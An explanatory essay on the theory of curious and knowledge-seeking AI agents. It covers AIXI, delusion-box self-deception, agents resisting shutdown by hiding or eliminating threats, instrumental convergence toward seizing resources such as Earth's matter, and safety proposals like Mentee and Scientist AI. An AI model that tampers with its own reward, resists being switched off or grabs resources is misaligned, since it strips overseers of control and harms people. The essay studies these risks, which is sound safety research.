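Language models first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, who often write about how fascinating consciousness is. A model that had learned only how these people talk might well name consciousness as its favourite subject and pick the letters about it. Szeider considers human-written training text the most plausible explanation for what the idle models did. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that a model's reflective and exploratory questions can encourage people to stay curious. But a model can learn to ask good questions by imitating people who wanted the answers, even if it doesn't want them itself.

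An imitated preference can still be a real disposition. If a model reliably picks philosophy over chores, that helps predict its behaviour, wherever the preference came from. But for an argument about how an advanced AI would act, the preference's origin matters less than whether it survives a change of instructions or incentives, and the coins were enough to shift Sonnet 4's preference.

Imitation is a bigger problem for an argument about pleasure, because the usual evidence of pleasure is what someone says they feel. Tagliabue and Dung point out that if training rewards a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none. The same is true of claims to have feelings, if training rewards those. Tagliabue and Dung also gave the Claude models a questionnaire about wellbeing, scored from 42 to 294. Asking Opus 4 to put its answers in a block of computer code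 raised its average from 178 to 204. Szeider had the six models rate the experience behind each run on a ten-point scale, and the same run could get a 1 from one model and a 9 from another.

Choices are less fragile than these reports, but they are evidence of wanting rather than liking. Berridge could look for signs of liking in a rat's face, but language models have no face. Good performance isn't evidence of liking either, since the chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without enjoying its wins. Tagliabue and Dung therefore argue only that if these models can be well or badly off at all, how far a model gets what it prefers is probably a guide to how well off it is.

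## What an ideal knowledge-seeking agent would do

Whether a real AI is curious depends on its design and training, but theorists can define an agent to be curious and work out how it would behave. Most of this work builds on AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI treats the world as an unknown computer program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It considers every program that fits its experience so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them all. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that another agent may get more reward in a particular world, but none can get more on average across all computable worlds, weighted in this way. No computer could run AIXI, because the weights are impossible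 to compute exactly, but it is useful for working out how an agent would pursue a given goal if its intelligence were not a limit.

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that AIXI needs a teacher to decide what to reward, because its rewards come from outside. He proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It learns and plans as AIXI does and differs only in how it is scored.

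### A box with two buttons

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give the agent's utility, or score, as:

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here h is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments still consistent with that history. An observation that rules out an environment lowers ρ(h) and so raises the score. The agent maximizes only its score at a fixed distance in the future, so it will choose actions that reveal little at first if they let it learn more later.

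Imagine a sealed box with two buttons. Each button lights either a green lamp or a red one, and always the same one. Four environments are possible, and the agent gives more weight to those with shorter programs:

| Environment | Left button | Right button | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | Green | 1/2 |
| B | Green | Red | 1/4 |
| C | Red | Green | 1/8 |
| D | Red | Red | 1/8 |

Before the agent presses anything, ρ(h) is 1 and the score is −1. The left button has a 3/4 chance of lighting the green lamp, which would leave A and B with a total weight of 3/4, and a 1/4 chance of lighting the red lamp, which would leave C and D with 1/4. The expected score is −(3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4), or about −0.63. The same calculation for the right button gives −0.53, because its colour is harder to predict. An agent with only one press would choose the right button. With two presses, it would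 try both and know which environment it was in.

An agent that finds itself in A ends with a final score of −1/2, while one that finds itself in C or D ends with −1/8. So the agent does best in a world it considered unlikely, which means a complex one, since longer programs get less weight. It can't choose which world it lives in, but it has a reason to examine the parts that are hardest to predict.

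### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses, which the agent can program to replace its observations with whatever it likes. They compared the knowledge-seeking agent with agents that seek reward, a goal or correct predictions.

The reward seeker programs the box to report the maximum reward at every step. If the maximum is 1 and the agent averages 0.5 without the box, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. Aslanides (2016) simulated something similar in *AIXIJS*, using a maze where one tile let the agent rewrite its own reward signal. The agent looked for the maze's ordinary reward until the special tile came within its planning range of six steps, then went straight there. Afterwards, every action brought the same enormous reward,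 so the agent had no reason to prefer one to another.

A goal-seeking agent has to judge from its observations whether it has reached its goal. A robot that wants to climb a mountain could make the box show it the view from the summit. In Ring and Orseau's version, the value of reaching the goal halves with each step the agent takes. If the climb takes ten steps and the false view takes three, the robot will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.

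The prediction seeker makes mistakes while it learns, but it needs fewer to learn that it has a delusion box than to learn everything else about its world. Once it knows about the box, it can program it to show a view that never changes and predict that view perfectly. This is the dark room from the debate about Friston's theory, except that the agent has built it.

A knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box. As Orseau explained to Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an agent can't put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. The formula gives the same result. Suppose all environments that contain a delusion box have a total prior weight of 1/10, and the true one has a weight of 1/1,000,000. An agent that watches only its own program can't tell these environments apart, so its score never rises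 above −1/10. If it looks at the world outside, its score can approach −1/1,000,000.

A reward seeker may lose interest in the world once it controls its own reward, but a knowledge seeker needs a world to study. This difference supports the hypothesis about AI. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence because it does what its designers specified, but an agent can do that without being good for people.

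They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving full proofs only where they can. Their argument about the knowledge seeker applies to an ideal version that already knows how its environment works, and they expect a version that has to learn this to eventually behave the same way. They claim only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, so the agent might still try it occasionally.

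### When the agent can die

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's program, so that the agent could in effect die. Under simplified conditions, the ideal reward seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box gives it all the reward it can get as long as nothing interferes with the agent's program. The prediction seeker has a harder problem, because it must observe the world to avoid danger, but doing so will cause it to make wrong predictions.

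The knowledge seeker also tries to survive, since a dead agent learns nothing, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous". It still has to take some risks, because a sealed vault might keep it safe forever but teach it nothing after the first day.

That caution could be bad for people, because anyone who might switch the agent off is a danger to it. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent with a goal might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and a knowledge seeker could do the same.

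Whether the agent avoids death also depends on how death is scored. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines agents that treat death as a reward of zero for ever, and discusses the suicidal behaviour of those whose rewards are all negative. The 2011 score, −ρ(h), is always negative. In Ring and Orseau's set-up this doesn't make death attractive, because a dead agent keeps a negative score that has stopped improving. But if a designer scored death as zero, the agent would do best by dying at once. Changing the score to 1 − ρ(h) would fix this without altering any of the agent's other choices.

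### A button that shows random numbers

An agent can't surprise itself with a program it has written, but a source of random noise can surprise it endlessly. Orseau's proof that his 2011 agent eventually explores optimally covers only worlds without randomness.

Adding a third button to the box, one that displays a random number from 1 to 100, shows what goes wrong in worlds with chance. ρ(h) is both the weight of the surviving environments and the probability that the agent originally gave to its history. Without chance, the agent can lower ρ(h) only by ruling out environments. With chance, it can also lower ρ(h) by watching a random number appear, even if all four environments gave that number the same probability.

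The table shows the expected value of the first press under the 2011 score, under surprise (which a closely related agent seeks) and under information gain.

| Button | 2011 score | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.63 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Right | −0.53 | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits |
| Random number | −0.01 | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

Agents with either of the first two scores would press the third button indefinitely, like the viewer of the noisy television.

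Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by making it seek information gain instead. They called the new version KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which also appears in the formula for free energy:

expected information gain = sum over all environments ν of w(ν) × D[ ν ‖ ξ ]

Here w(ν) is the weight the agent currently gives to environment ν, and ξ is the agent's overall prediction, the weighted average of the environments' predictions. An action is worth taking when the environments' predictions of its result differ. All four environments give the same prediction for the random number, so each prediction matches the average and the divergence is zero.

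Orseau and colleagues showed that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. They also showed that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), AIXI generally can't do this because it learns reliably only about the course of action it follows.

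### Two hundred steps in a maze

Aslanides compared the three versions in a 10-by-10 grid maze. One tile was a dispenser, which gave a reward three times in four when the agent stood on it. The knowledge seekers did not value the reward itself, but they could learn where the dispenser was. Each agent took 200 steps, and Aslanides averaged the results over 50 runs. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of the same agents, notes that the knowledge seekers differ from a standard reward seeker only in their scores, so differences in behaviour should come from what they seek.

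In one test, Aslanides put a source of random observations next to the starting point. The 2011 agent and the surprise seeker stayed to watch it and stopped exploring. KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze as usual.

The differences were smaller in the ordinary maze, and they depended on what the agents believed at the start. Some agents knew there was exactly one dispenser and only had to find it. Others thought any tile might be a dispenser, so they learned nothing about the other tiles from finding one.

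| Agent | Share of maze explored if any tile might be a dispenser | Share explored if it knew there was only one |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| 2011 agent | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Surprise seeker | 72.7% | 65.9% |

An agent that knew there was only one dispenser had nothing more to learn after finding it. The 2011 agent and the surprise seeker then stayed on the dispenser, because its irregular output was the only remaining source of noise. KL-KSA instead wandered at random, which sometimes took it to new tiles. The results in the second column varied widely between runs because an agent that found the dispenser early stopped exploring early.

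These agents were rough approximations of the ideal ones, and not all of the results make sense. When the agents knew there was one dispenser, the 2011 agent and the surprise seeker collected more reward than the reward seeker. The dispenser was also the noisiest tile, which gave those two an accidental advantage, but Aslanides still expected the reward seeker to win and found no good explanation for its loss. He also suspects the surprise seeker did badly in the first column partly because his planning software couldn't handle a score with no upper limit. The noise test is more convincing because the theory predicted its result and the effect was large.

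### Why the curious cat dies

None of these mazes contained anything dangerous. In a dangerous world, an agent has to weigh exploration against its risks, and AIXI can explore far too little. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs starting beliefs under which AIXI expects to go to "hell", where it never gets reward again, if it departs from some arbitrary plan. AIXI will stick to the plan as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it, so it never finds out that there is no hell. In a demonstration by Aslanides, the maze had no traps, but a reward seeker that was 99 per cent sure the neighbouring tiles were traps sat in a corner for the whole run.

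A knowledge seeker with the same beliefs would leave the corner, because it learns nothing by sitting still. Finding out whether the next tile is a trap would give it only 0.08 bits of information, but the step also has a 1 per cent chance of opening up the rest of the maze.

Theorists have therefore added knowledge seeking to reward seekers to make them explore more. BayesExp normally pursues reward, but explores as KL-KSA would whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold that falls over time. Agents like this can be *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any computable environment, the reward they can expect eventually gets as close as you like to the best they could still obtain (for BayesExp, on average over time).

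Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent with this guarantee will almost certainly end up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a button 50 times without benefit. Its experience is consistent with a world in which the 51st press brings the maximum reward forever. That world is computable, so the guarantee covers it, and an agent that never pressed the button again would miss the reward. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses, so the agent can try the button less and less often but can never stop.

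The same goes for dangerous actions. If an action has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid destruction only if it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because they reason that a person can seriously harm themselves with even a pen, so an advanced agent that has no way to do so must have lost most of its abilities.

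The theorem assumes that the agent can't attain near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that did could stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far would be destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

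The proof covers any event that would show up in the agent's history, not just the agent's own destruction. If the agent kept getting chances to start a fire that would destroy a city, it would eventually either start one or lose the ability to do so.

### A door that might lock

The theorem is compatible with the result that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps, because the two results are about agents with different goals. The agent in the theorem has to do well in every computable world, so it can't ignore even a very unlikely one. KL-KSA compares the information it expects to gain from an action with the information it might lose, and very unlikely worlds affect that comparison very little.

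Suppose KL-KSA can learn 100 bits by exploring a building. Another room would teach it 5 more bits, but the door has a one-in-ten chance of locking behind it forever. If it enters that room first, it can expect to learn 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95 bits. If it explores the rest of the building first, it will learn all 105 bits, so an agent that doesn't mind waiting will leave the risky room until last.

It will still go in eventually, once it has nothing left to learn outside and being locked in no longer reduces what it can learn. KL-KSA is careful only while it has something better to explore, and it can't avoid a trap it has no reason to suspect. It also doesn't avoid trapping anyone else, unless doing so would reduce what it can learn.

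### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves the dangerous exploring to a mentor. Mentee sometimes hands control to the mentor and watches what happens, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information by watching. The rest of the time, it takes whatever actions it believes will bring the most reward.

They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero. The second result depends on Mentee starting with finite uncertainty. If it kept asking for help at a steady rate, it would gain infinite information, which is more than there is to learn.

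They tested Mentee in another 10-by-10 maze, in which each tile had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that permanently took away 30 points per step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than its mentor. It also collected more than BayesExp and two other asymptotically optimal agents, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7 per cent of its steps.

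Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to a parent who makes a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Mentee explores only under guidance, but it could still destroy itself when acting alone if it misjudged an unfamiliar situation, and they don't claim that it is safe overall. They also assume that the mentor is trustworthy.

A program that imitates the mentor would be cheaper than a real mentor, but it may not be an adequate replacement. Developers of language models already do something similar when they train a model to earn reward while staying close to an earlier model that only predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) that such a restriction can fail when it keeps a system close to a prediction of trusted behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

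Mentee is also not a pure knowledge seeker. It uses information gain to decide when to ask for help, but its goal is reward, so someone must again decide what to reward.

### When there is little left to learn

If KL-KSA learned everything it could, every action would be worth 0 bits, so it would move at random, as it did in the simulation. This was harmless in an empty maze, but a powerful agent acting at random among people could do a great deal of harm, and its score would give it no reason to choose safer actions.

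In a world as complicated as ours, the agent might never reach that point. Aslanides notes that some hypotheses are impossible to rule out, such as the idea that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. When Tuesday passes, the agent can consider the same idea about the following Tuesday, so there may always be a little information left to gain.

But this would not make the agent try less hard to learn. A person who has nearly finished a puzzle may leave out the last piece because they would rather have dinner. A pure knowledge seeker has no other goal. If the most informative plan available offers only a thousandth of a bit, the agent will still follow it, however much matter and energy it takes from others and however much suffering it causes them.

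### No term for other people

None of these formulas has a separate term for people. AIXI and its relatives treat a person as just part of the program that produces their observations. Suppose a knowledge seeker could perform the same operation on a patient with or without an anaesthetic. It would score the two options equally if it expected to learn the same amount from each, but it would leave out the anaesthetic if it expected to learn slightly more from a patient who was awake. It might predict the patient's pain very accurately, but the pain would affect its choice only through what it could learn.

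Mentee could do better with a considerate mentor, because it wouldn't explore in ways the mentor would refuse to. But when it acts alone, it follows the mentor's considerate behavior only if it expects that to bring more reward.

A designer could add concern for people to the score. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a general class of utility functions for agents like AIXI, of which knowledge seeking is one. The designer would have to define people's welfare in terms of things the agent can observe, and decide how many bits of knowledge would justify a given amount of harm. The addition would also bring back a problem that the pure knowledge seeker avoids, because an agent that judges people's welfare by what it observes could program its delusion box to show it happy people.

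## Whether a novelty-seeking agent would consume the world's resources

The danger from a pure knowledge seeker depends partly on how much matter and energy its learning requires, and on whether it would learn more by studying the living world or by building instruments out of it.

### A chess robot robs a bank

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot would play better with more computing power, and it could spend money on chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, since nothing in its goal counts against either. It also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly counteracts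 them.

Much the same would be true of a robot that collected stamps. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the general version, the "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few intermediate ones, such as surviving and gathering resources. They also mention an example closer to curiosity from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory, might consume Earth to build supercomputers.

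The chess robot seeks information only because it helps with chess. Omohundro expects such systems to get it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. A novelty seeker has a more direct reason to do all of these, because it seeks information for its own sake. Seeing fainter galaxies takes a bigger telescope, and testing a theory about particles may take an accelerator. The agent also has to store and interpret its observations.

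### The price of forgetting

Physics sets a minimum cost for part of this work. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. A memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. The basic laws of physics don't let two states merge without trace, so the difference has to go into the surroundings. *Physics of Computation and Information* gives the size of the cost:

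minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase about 350 billion billion bits. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of deep space, the minimum is a hundredth as much. An agent that cared about efficiency might therefore prefer to think somewhere cold and far from Earth.

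A computer can avoid some of this energy use by not erasing anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a machine can keep a record of its intermediate steps, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record. Omohundro (2007) expects self-improving systems to adopt this reversible computing, along with data compression. But an agent can't run the outside world backwards to clear its record of what it saw. Once its memory is full of observations it can't compress any further, it must either erase some of them, which takes energy, or build more memory, which takes matter.

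Heat isn't the only physical cost. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, also count the time, entropy and free energy that computation requires. (Free energy here means energy available to do work, not Friston's measure of surprise.)

Landauer's limit is a weak reason to expect an agent to take over a planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. A computer operating at Landauer's limit at room temperature could erase more than 10²⁷ bits with that energy. They estimate that the living matter on an average square metre of land holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. An agent short of energy would therefore gain much more in the long run from covering a forest with solar panels than from burning the trees, though either would destroy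 the forest.

The agent's open-ended goal could drive it to take so much. Even when the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of something, it can use spare resources to check again.

An agent that generated its own rewards might still consume the world's resources. Daniel Dewey argues, according to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, that even an AI that rewards itself may keep gathering energy, space and time, and protect itself from interference, so that nobody can stop it. An agent that got all its novelty from Yudkowsky's encryption machine would also have a reason to expand, because more hardware would let it run more machines.

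### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the argument about resources into theorems. They divide the universe into regions and score an outcome by adding up how much the agent values each region's final state. The agent can use resources in a region and sometimes get more back, as when solar panels produce more energy than it took to make them. They call such a plan a "cheap lunch".

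If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but could make a net gain of resources there that would let it get something it wants elsewhere, then every best plan involves taking resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, its best plans still involve taking resources from it whenever the gain elsewhere would be greater than the most it could lose there.

Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives more weight to some regions than others. If a region has no weight, the agent will almost always burn everything in it, or all but one bit. If the region has some weight, the agent will still burn the 0s or turn them into 1s, and it may burn some of the 1s if it can use the energy in a region it values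 more.

Curiosity gives a novelty-seeking agent some reason to value a living region, but the agent might still change it. For example, it might rearrange a forest to produce surprises more often.

The theorems don't fit a novelty seeker perfectly, because they assume that the values of different regions add up, and information often overlaps. An agent would learn less than twice as much from two nearly identical forests as from one, so it might protect one and turn the other into instruments.

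### Eggs in a drawer

The case for restraint is that complicated things are hard to replace. An agent that burns a library for heat loses everything it hasn't yet read, and an ecosystem contains far more than anyone has recorded. The agent also can't know which parts will matter. In the 1960s, the biologist Derek Ratcliffe used old peregrine falcon eggs from collections to show that the shells had become thinner after the pesticide DDT came into use. The people who collected those eggs in the early twentieth century had no idea that this would happen.

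Environmental economists call the value of keeping such possibilities open *option value*. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod pointed out that people may be willing to pay to preserve a park they might never visit, because they want to be able to visit it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that delaying development can be valuable even to someone who doesn't mind risk, if the development is irreversible and waiting will bring better information.

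Suppose an agent could clear a wetland and build instruments that would give it 60 units of information. There is a one-in-four chance that next year it will come across a question it can answer only by studying the wetland, and the answer would be worth 200 units. Otherwise it would learn nothing more from the wetland. If the agent had to make a final decision now, it would clear the wetland, because keeping it is worth only 50 units on average.

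Now suppose the agent can wait a year, but would then learn 55 units from the instruments instead of 60. If the question comes up, the agent keeps the wetland and gets 200 units. If not, it clears the wetland and gets 55. The average is 91 units, so the agent should wait. It should wait even if the delay reduced what it learns from the instruments by 46 units instead of 5.

This is a good argument against hasty destruction, but it only justifies keeping the wetland while the agent expects to learn something that could change its decision. In three cases out of four, the agent in the example clears the wetland a year later. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, because sunlight that nobody collects today can't be collected later. Omohundro adds that a system will try to acquire resources early, to use them for longer and to get them before its rivals do.

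The falcon eggs show another limit, because they were useful to Ratcliffe even though the birds inside them had been dead for decades. An agent might satisfy much of its future curiosity with frozen samples and a detailed scan, and then use the land for something else. It would still miss whatever the living system would have done later, unless it could simulate that well enough from the scan.

### Planets that nobody touches

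Martyn Fogg applied similar reasoning to whole civilisations in 1987, to explain why we see no sign of aliens. In his *interdict hypothesis*, old civilisations spread through the galaxy long before humans existed. By now they would have all the matter and energy they need, and would value knowledge most. A planet with its own life would be a source of knowledge they couldn't replace, so they would have agreed to leave such planets alone.

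Fogg's civilisations behave as the hypothesis about AI predicts. But they are meant to explain why we have detected no alien civilisations, which is just as easy to explain if none exist.

The idea also needs a lot of cooperation. *Spatio-Temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis* (2011) discusses this problem for a similar proposal, that aliens treat Earth as a nature reserve. Every civilisation would have to share that motive, since a single one that didn't could contact Earth. Thomas Hair suggested that the first civilisation might have guided all the later ones towards a common culture. For AI, the equivalent would be one curious system powerful enough to restrain the others. Without it, an AI that wanted to watch the forest grow could lose it to another that wanted to use it for instruments.

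Fogg also assumes that civilisations with plenty will stop wanting more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to a similar claim, that powerful AIs would leave people alone because space has so many resources. They argue that an agent can mine both the asteroids and Earth, and will do both unless it would lose more than it gained by taking Earth's resources.

### A forest or a telescope

A simple model shows what the agent's choice depends on. Suppose a living region teaches an agent 10 units of information a year for as long as the agent leaves it alone. Dismantling the region would teach it 100 units at once. The agent could then build instruments from the matter, which would teach it x units a year. After t years, the totals are:

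leave it alone: 10t

dismantle it: 100 + xt

| Plan | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Dismantle it, poor instruments (x = 1) | 110 | 150 | 200 |
| Dismantle it, good instruments (x = 15) | 250 | 850 | 1,600 |
| Leave it alone, but its yield halves every 10 years | 72 | 140 | 144 |

With poor instruments, leaving the region alone overtakes dismantling it after about 11 years. Better instruments delay this to 20 years if x is 5 and 100 years if x is 9, and it never happens if x is 10 or more. With good instruments, dismantling the region is better from the first day, and its lead grows by 5 units every year.

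The last row is for a region where the agent gradually runs out of things to learn. If the yield falls smoothly, the agent can never learn more than 144 units from the region, and the total stays below that from even the poor instruments. The gap is smallest after 33 years, at about 3 units. A small change in the assumptions reverses this. If the yield stays at 10 for ten years, then drops to 5 for the next ten and so on, leaving the region alone is ahead from about year 13 to year 100.

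These comparisons assume the agent must choose on the first day, but it could also leave the region alone for a while and dismantle it later. With a smoothly falling yield and poor instruments, its best plan is to wait 33 years, until it learns no more per year from the region than it would from the instruments. Over 50 years it then learns 247 units, compared with 150 if it dismantles the region immediately and 140 if it never does. This assumes that it still learns 100 new units from dismantling the region after the wait. So a declining yield gives a patient agent a reason to dismantle the region eventually, but no reason to hurry.

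Even a constant yield doesn't protect the region completely. An agent with poor instruments that knew it had exactly 50 years would leave the region alone until the last day and then take it apart, for a total of 600 units instead of 500.

Impatience makes the agent more likely to dismantle the region. An agent that discounts future information by more than 9 per cent a year will do so immediately, even when x is 1, because it values 100 units now more than an extra 9 units every year for ever.

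The outcome therefore depends mostly on how x compares with the new information the region can still provide. Barren rock helps protect the region, because the agent can build instruments from rock without giving up the region's 10 units a year. A sensible agent would use the asteroids first. But if x is 15, it will want the living region as well once the barren matter runs out. Better technology would probably raise x over time.

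A more intelligent agent could also run out of things to learn from the region sooner. A forest that would occupy human biologists for a thousand years might occupy a much faster agent for one year. The region is safest if it keeps producing things the agent can't predict, as evolution and human culture may do.

How the agent scores information matters just as much. An agent that seeks compression progress doesn't need instruments that observe anything. It could build encryption machines, which would make x enormous. An agent that counts static as novelty could build random-number generators. Only an agent rewarded for real discoveries about the world has to compare what it could learn from the forest with what it could learn from a telescope.

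Simulations could test at least part of this reasoning. Gruaz and Aslanides tested their curious agents in mazes whose rooms the agents could not dismantle for parts. A better test would give the agent a world where some regions keep changing in ways it can learn, and let it convert any region into sensors or memory. Researchers could then vary x and see when the agent starts dismantling regions.

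### Coffee beans and old ladies

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems like those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares show much less than people suppose. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

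Thorstad accepts that an agent with no concern for people would probably treat them badly, but he doesn't find this surprising. If the agent does care about a region, the theorem's result depends on how much it cares. Thorstad sees no reason why designers couldn't make it care a great deal about the region where people live, which would give it a reason to move resources there.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning a given set of rewards to different situations, an agent does better by keeping more options open. Being shut down leaves no options, so most such agents would avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that they would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

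Thorstad objects that we can learn little about which goals designers will choose by counting goals in this way. Someone who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the values among these actions would make helping her the wrong choice, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. He also points out that the theorem would apply equally to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless situations that an agent can enter but never leave. If most agents really prefer more options, designers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland.

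Does any of this help a novelty seeker?

Most of this criticism doesn't apply to an agent that seeks only novelty. Thorstad's main complaint is that the theorems are meant to cover nearly all goals while assuming almost nothing about them. Here we know the goal, so we don't need to count the alternatives. The agent also has no second goal to restrain it, the way Thorstad's concern for fairness keeps him from robbing banks. It would also soon get bored of counting sheep in Dreamland.

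Thorstad helpfully asks how far the agent would go. A curious agent has a use for resources, but in the model it may or may not take everything. He also reports Dmitri Gallow's argument that an agent that wants to keep its options open might have a reason *not* to disempower people, because doing so could leave it with fewer agents to interact with. This reason might well apply to a novelty seeker, though Gallow's argument concerns options in general, not information.

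Thorstad's suggested remedies are even more useful. One is to have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge a plan morally acceptable, or at least not catastrophic, and multiply the plan's value by that probability. Suppose an agent would gain 850 units of information by dismantling a region, but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that people would accept this. That plan scores 85. Leaving the region alone would yield 500 units and is 99 per cent likely to be acceptable, so it scores 495 and the agent chooses it.

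The remedy would backfire with Orseau's 2011 agent, because its score is always negative. Multiplying a negative number by a small probability makes it larger, so the agent would prefer the plans people hate. Even when the remedy works, the agent is restrained by the concern for people's judgement that its designers added, not by curiosity.

### Understanding without wanting

A more radical solution is to build an AI that understands the world but doesn't want anything from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

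They argue that an AI becomes dangerous in the way they fear only if it combines intelligence, goals and the ability to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it would have very little ability to act, since it could only give probabilities. It would also start afresh with every question, so it couldn't carry a long-term plan from one question to the next.

Scientist AI could still help people make discoveries. To find a good experiment, it would propose a candidate, pick a theory it considered plausible, and predict the result if that theory were true. Repeating this many times would let it estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty. The ideal knowledge seeker pursues this same information gain, but Scientist AI would only report which experiments offered a lot of it, and people would decide whether to run them.

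Bengio and colleagues recognise that optimising information gain is risky, because the AI might suggest tampering with the source of the information instead of studying the world. They propose excluding such tampering from the experiments the AI can consider. A second copy of the system would estimate the probability that an experiment would cause harm, and block the experiment if that probability was too high.

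A system without goals is also easy to turn into an agent that pursues one. Someone could ask the system what to do next to achieve some aim, carry out its answer, tell it what happened, and ask again. If the aim was to learn as much as possible, the result would be an agent with all the problems of other knowledge-seeking agents.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build a safer alternative to current AI. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million in September 2026 to speed up work on Scientist AI.

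*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument that the system would stay free of goals. Training would never reward a prediction for what happened after somebody used it, so the system would have no stake in the outcome. Its data would also distinguish facts from people's statements. If someone wrote that they wanted to live for ever, the system would learn that a person had written this and try to explain why, instead of learning to want it too.

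They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would push it to do so. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They also specify what the data-labelling method must achieve, but don't yet have a finished algorithm for it.

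If the approach works, an AI could learn about the world without seeking to consume its resources. Scientist AI should become more accurate with more computing power, so the people who use it would still have a reason to give it more chips and electricity. But they would also have other uses for the land this would require.

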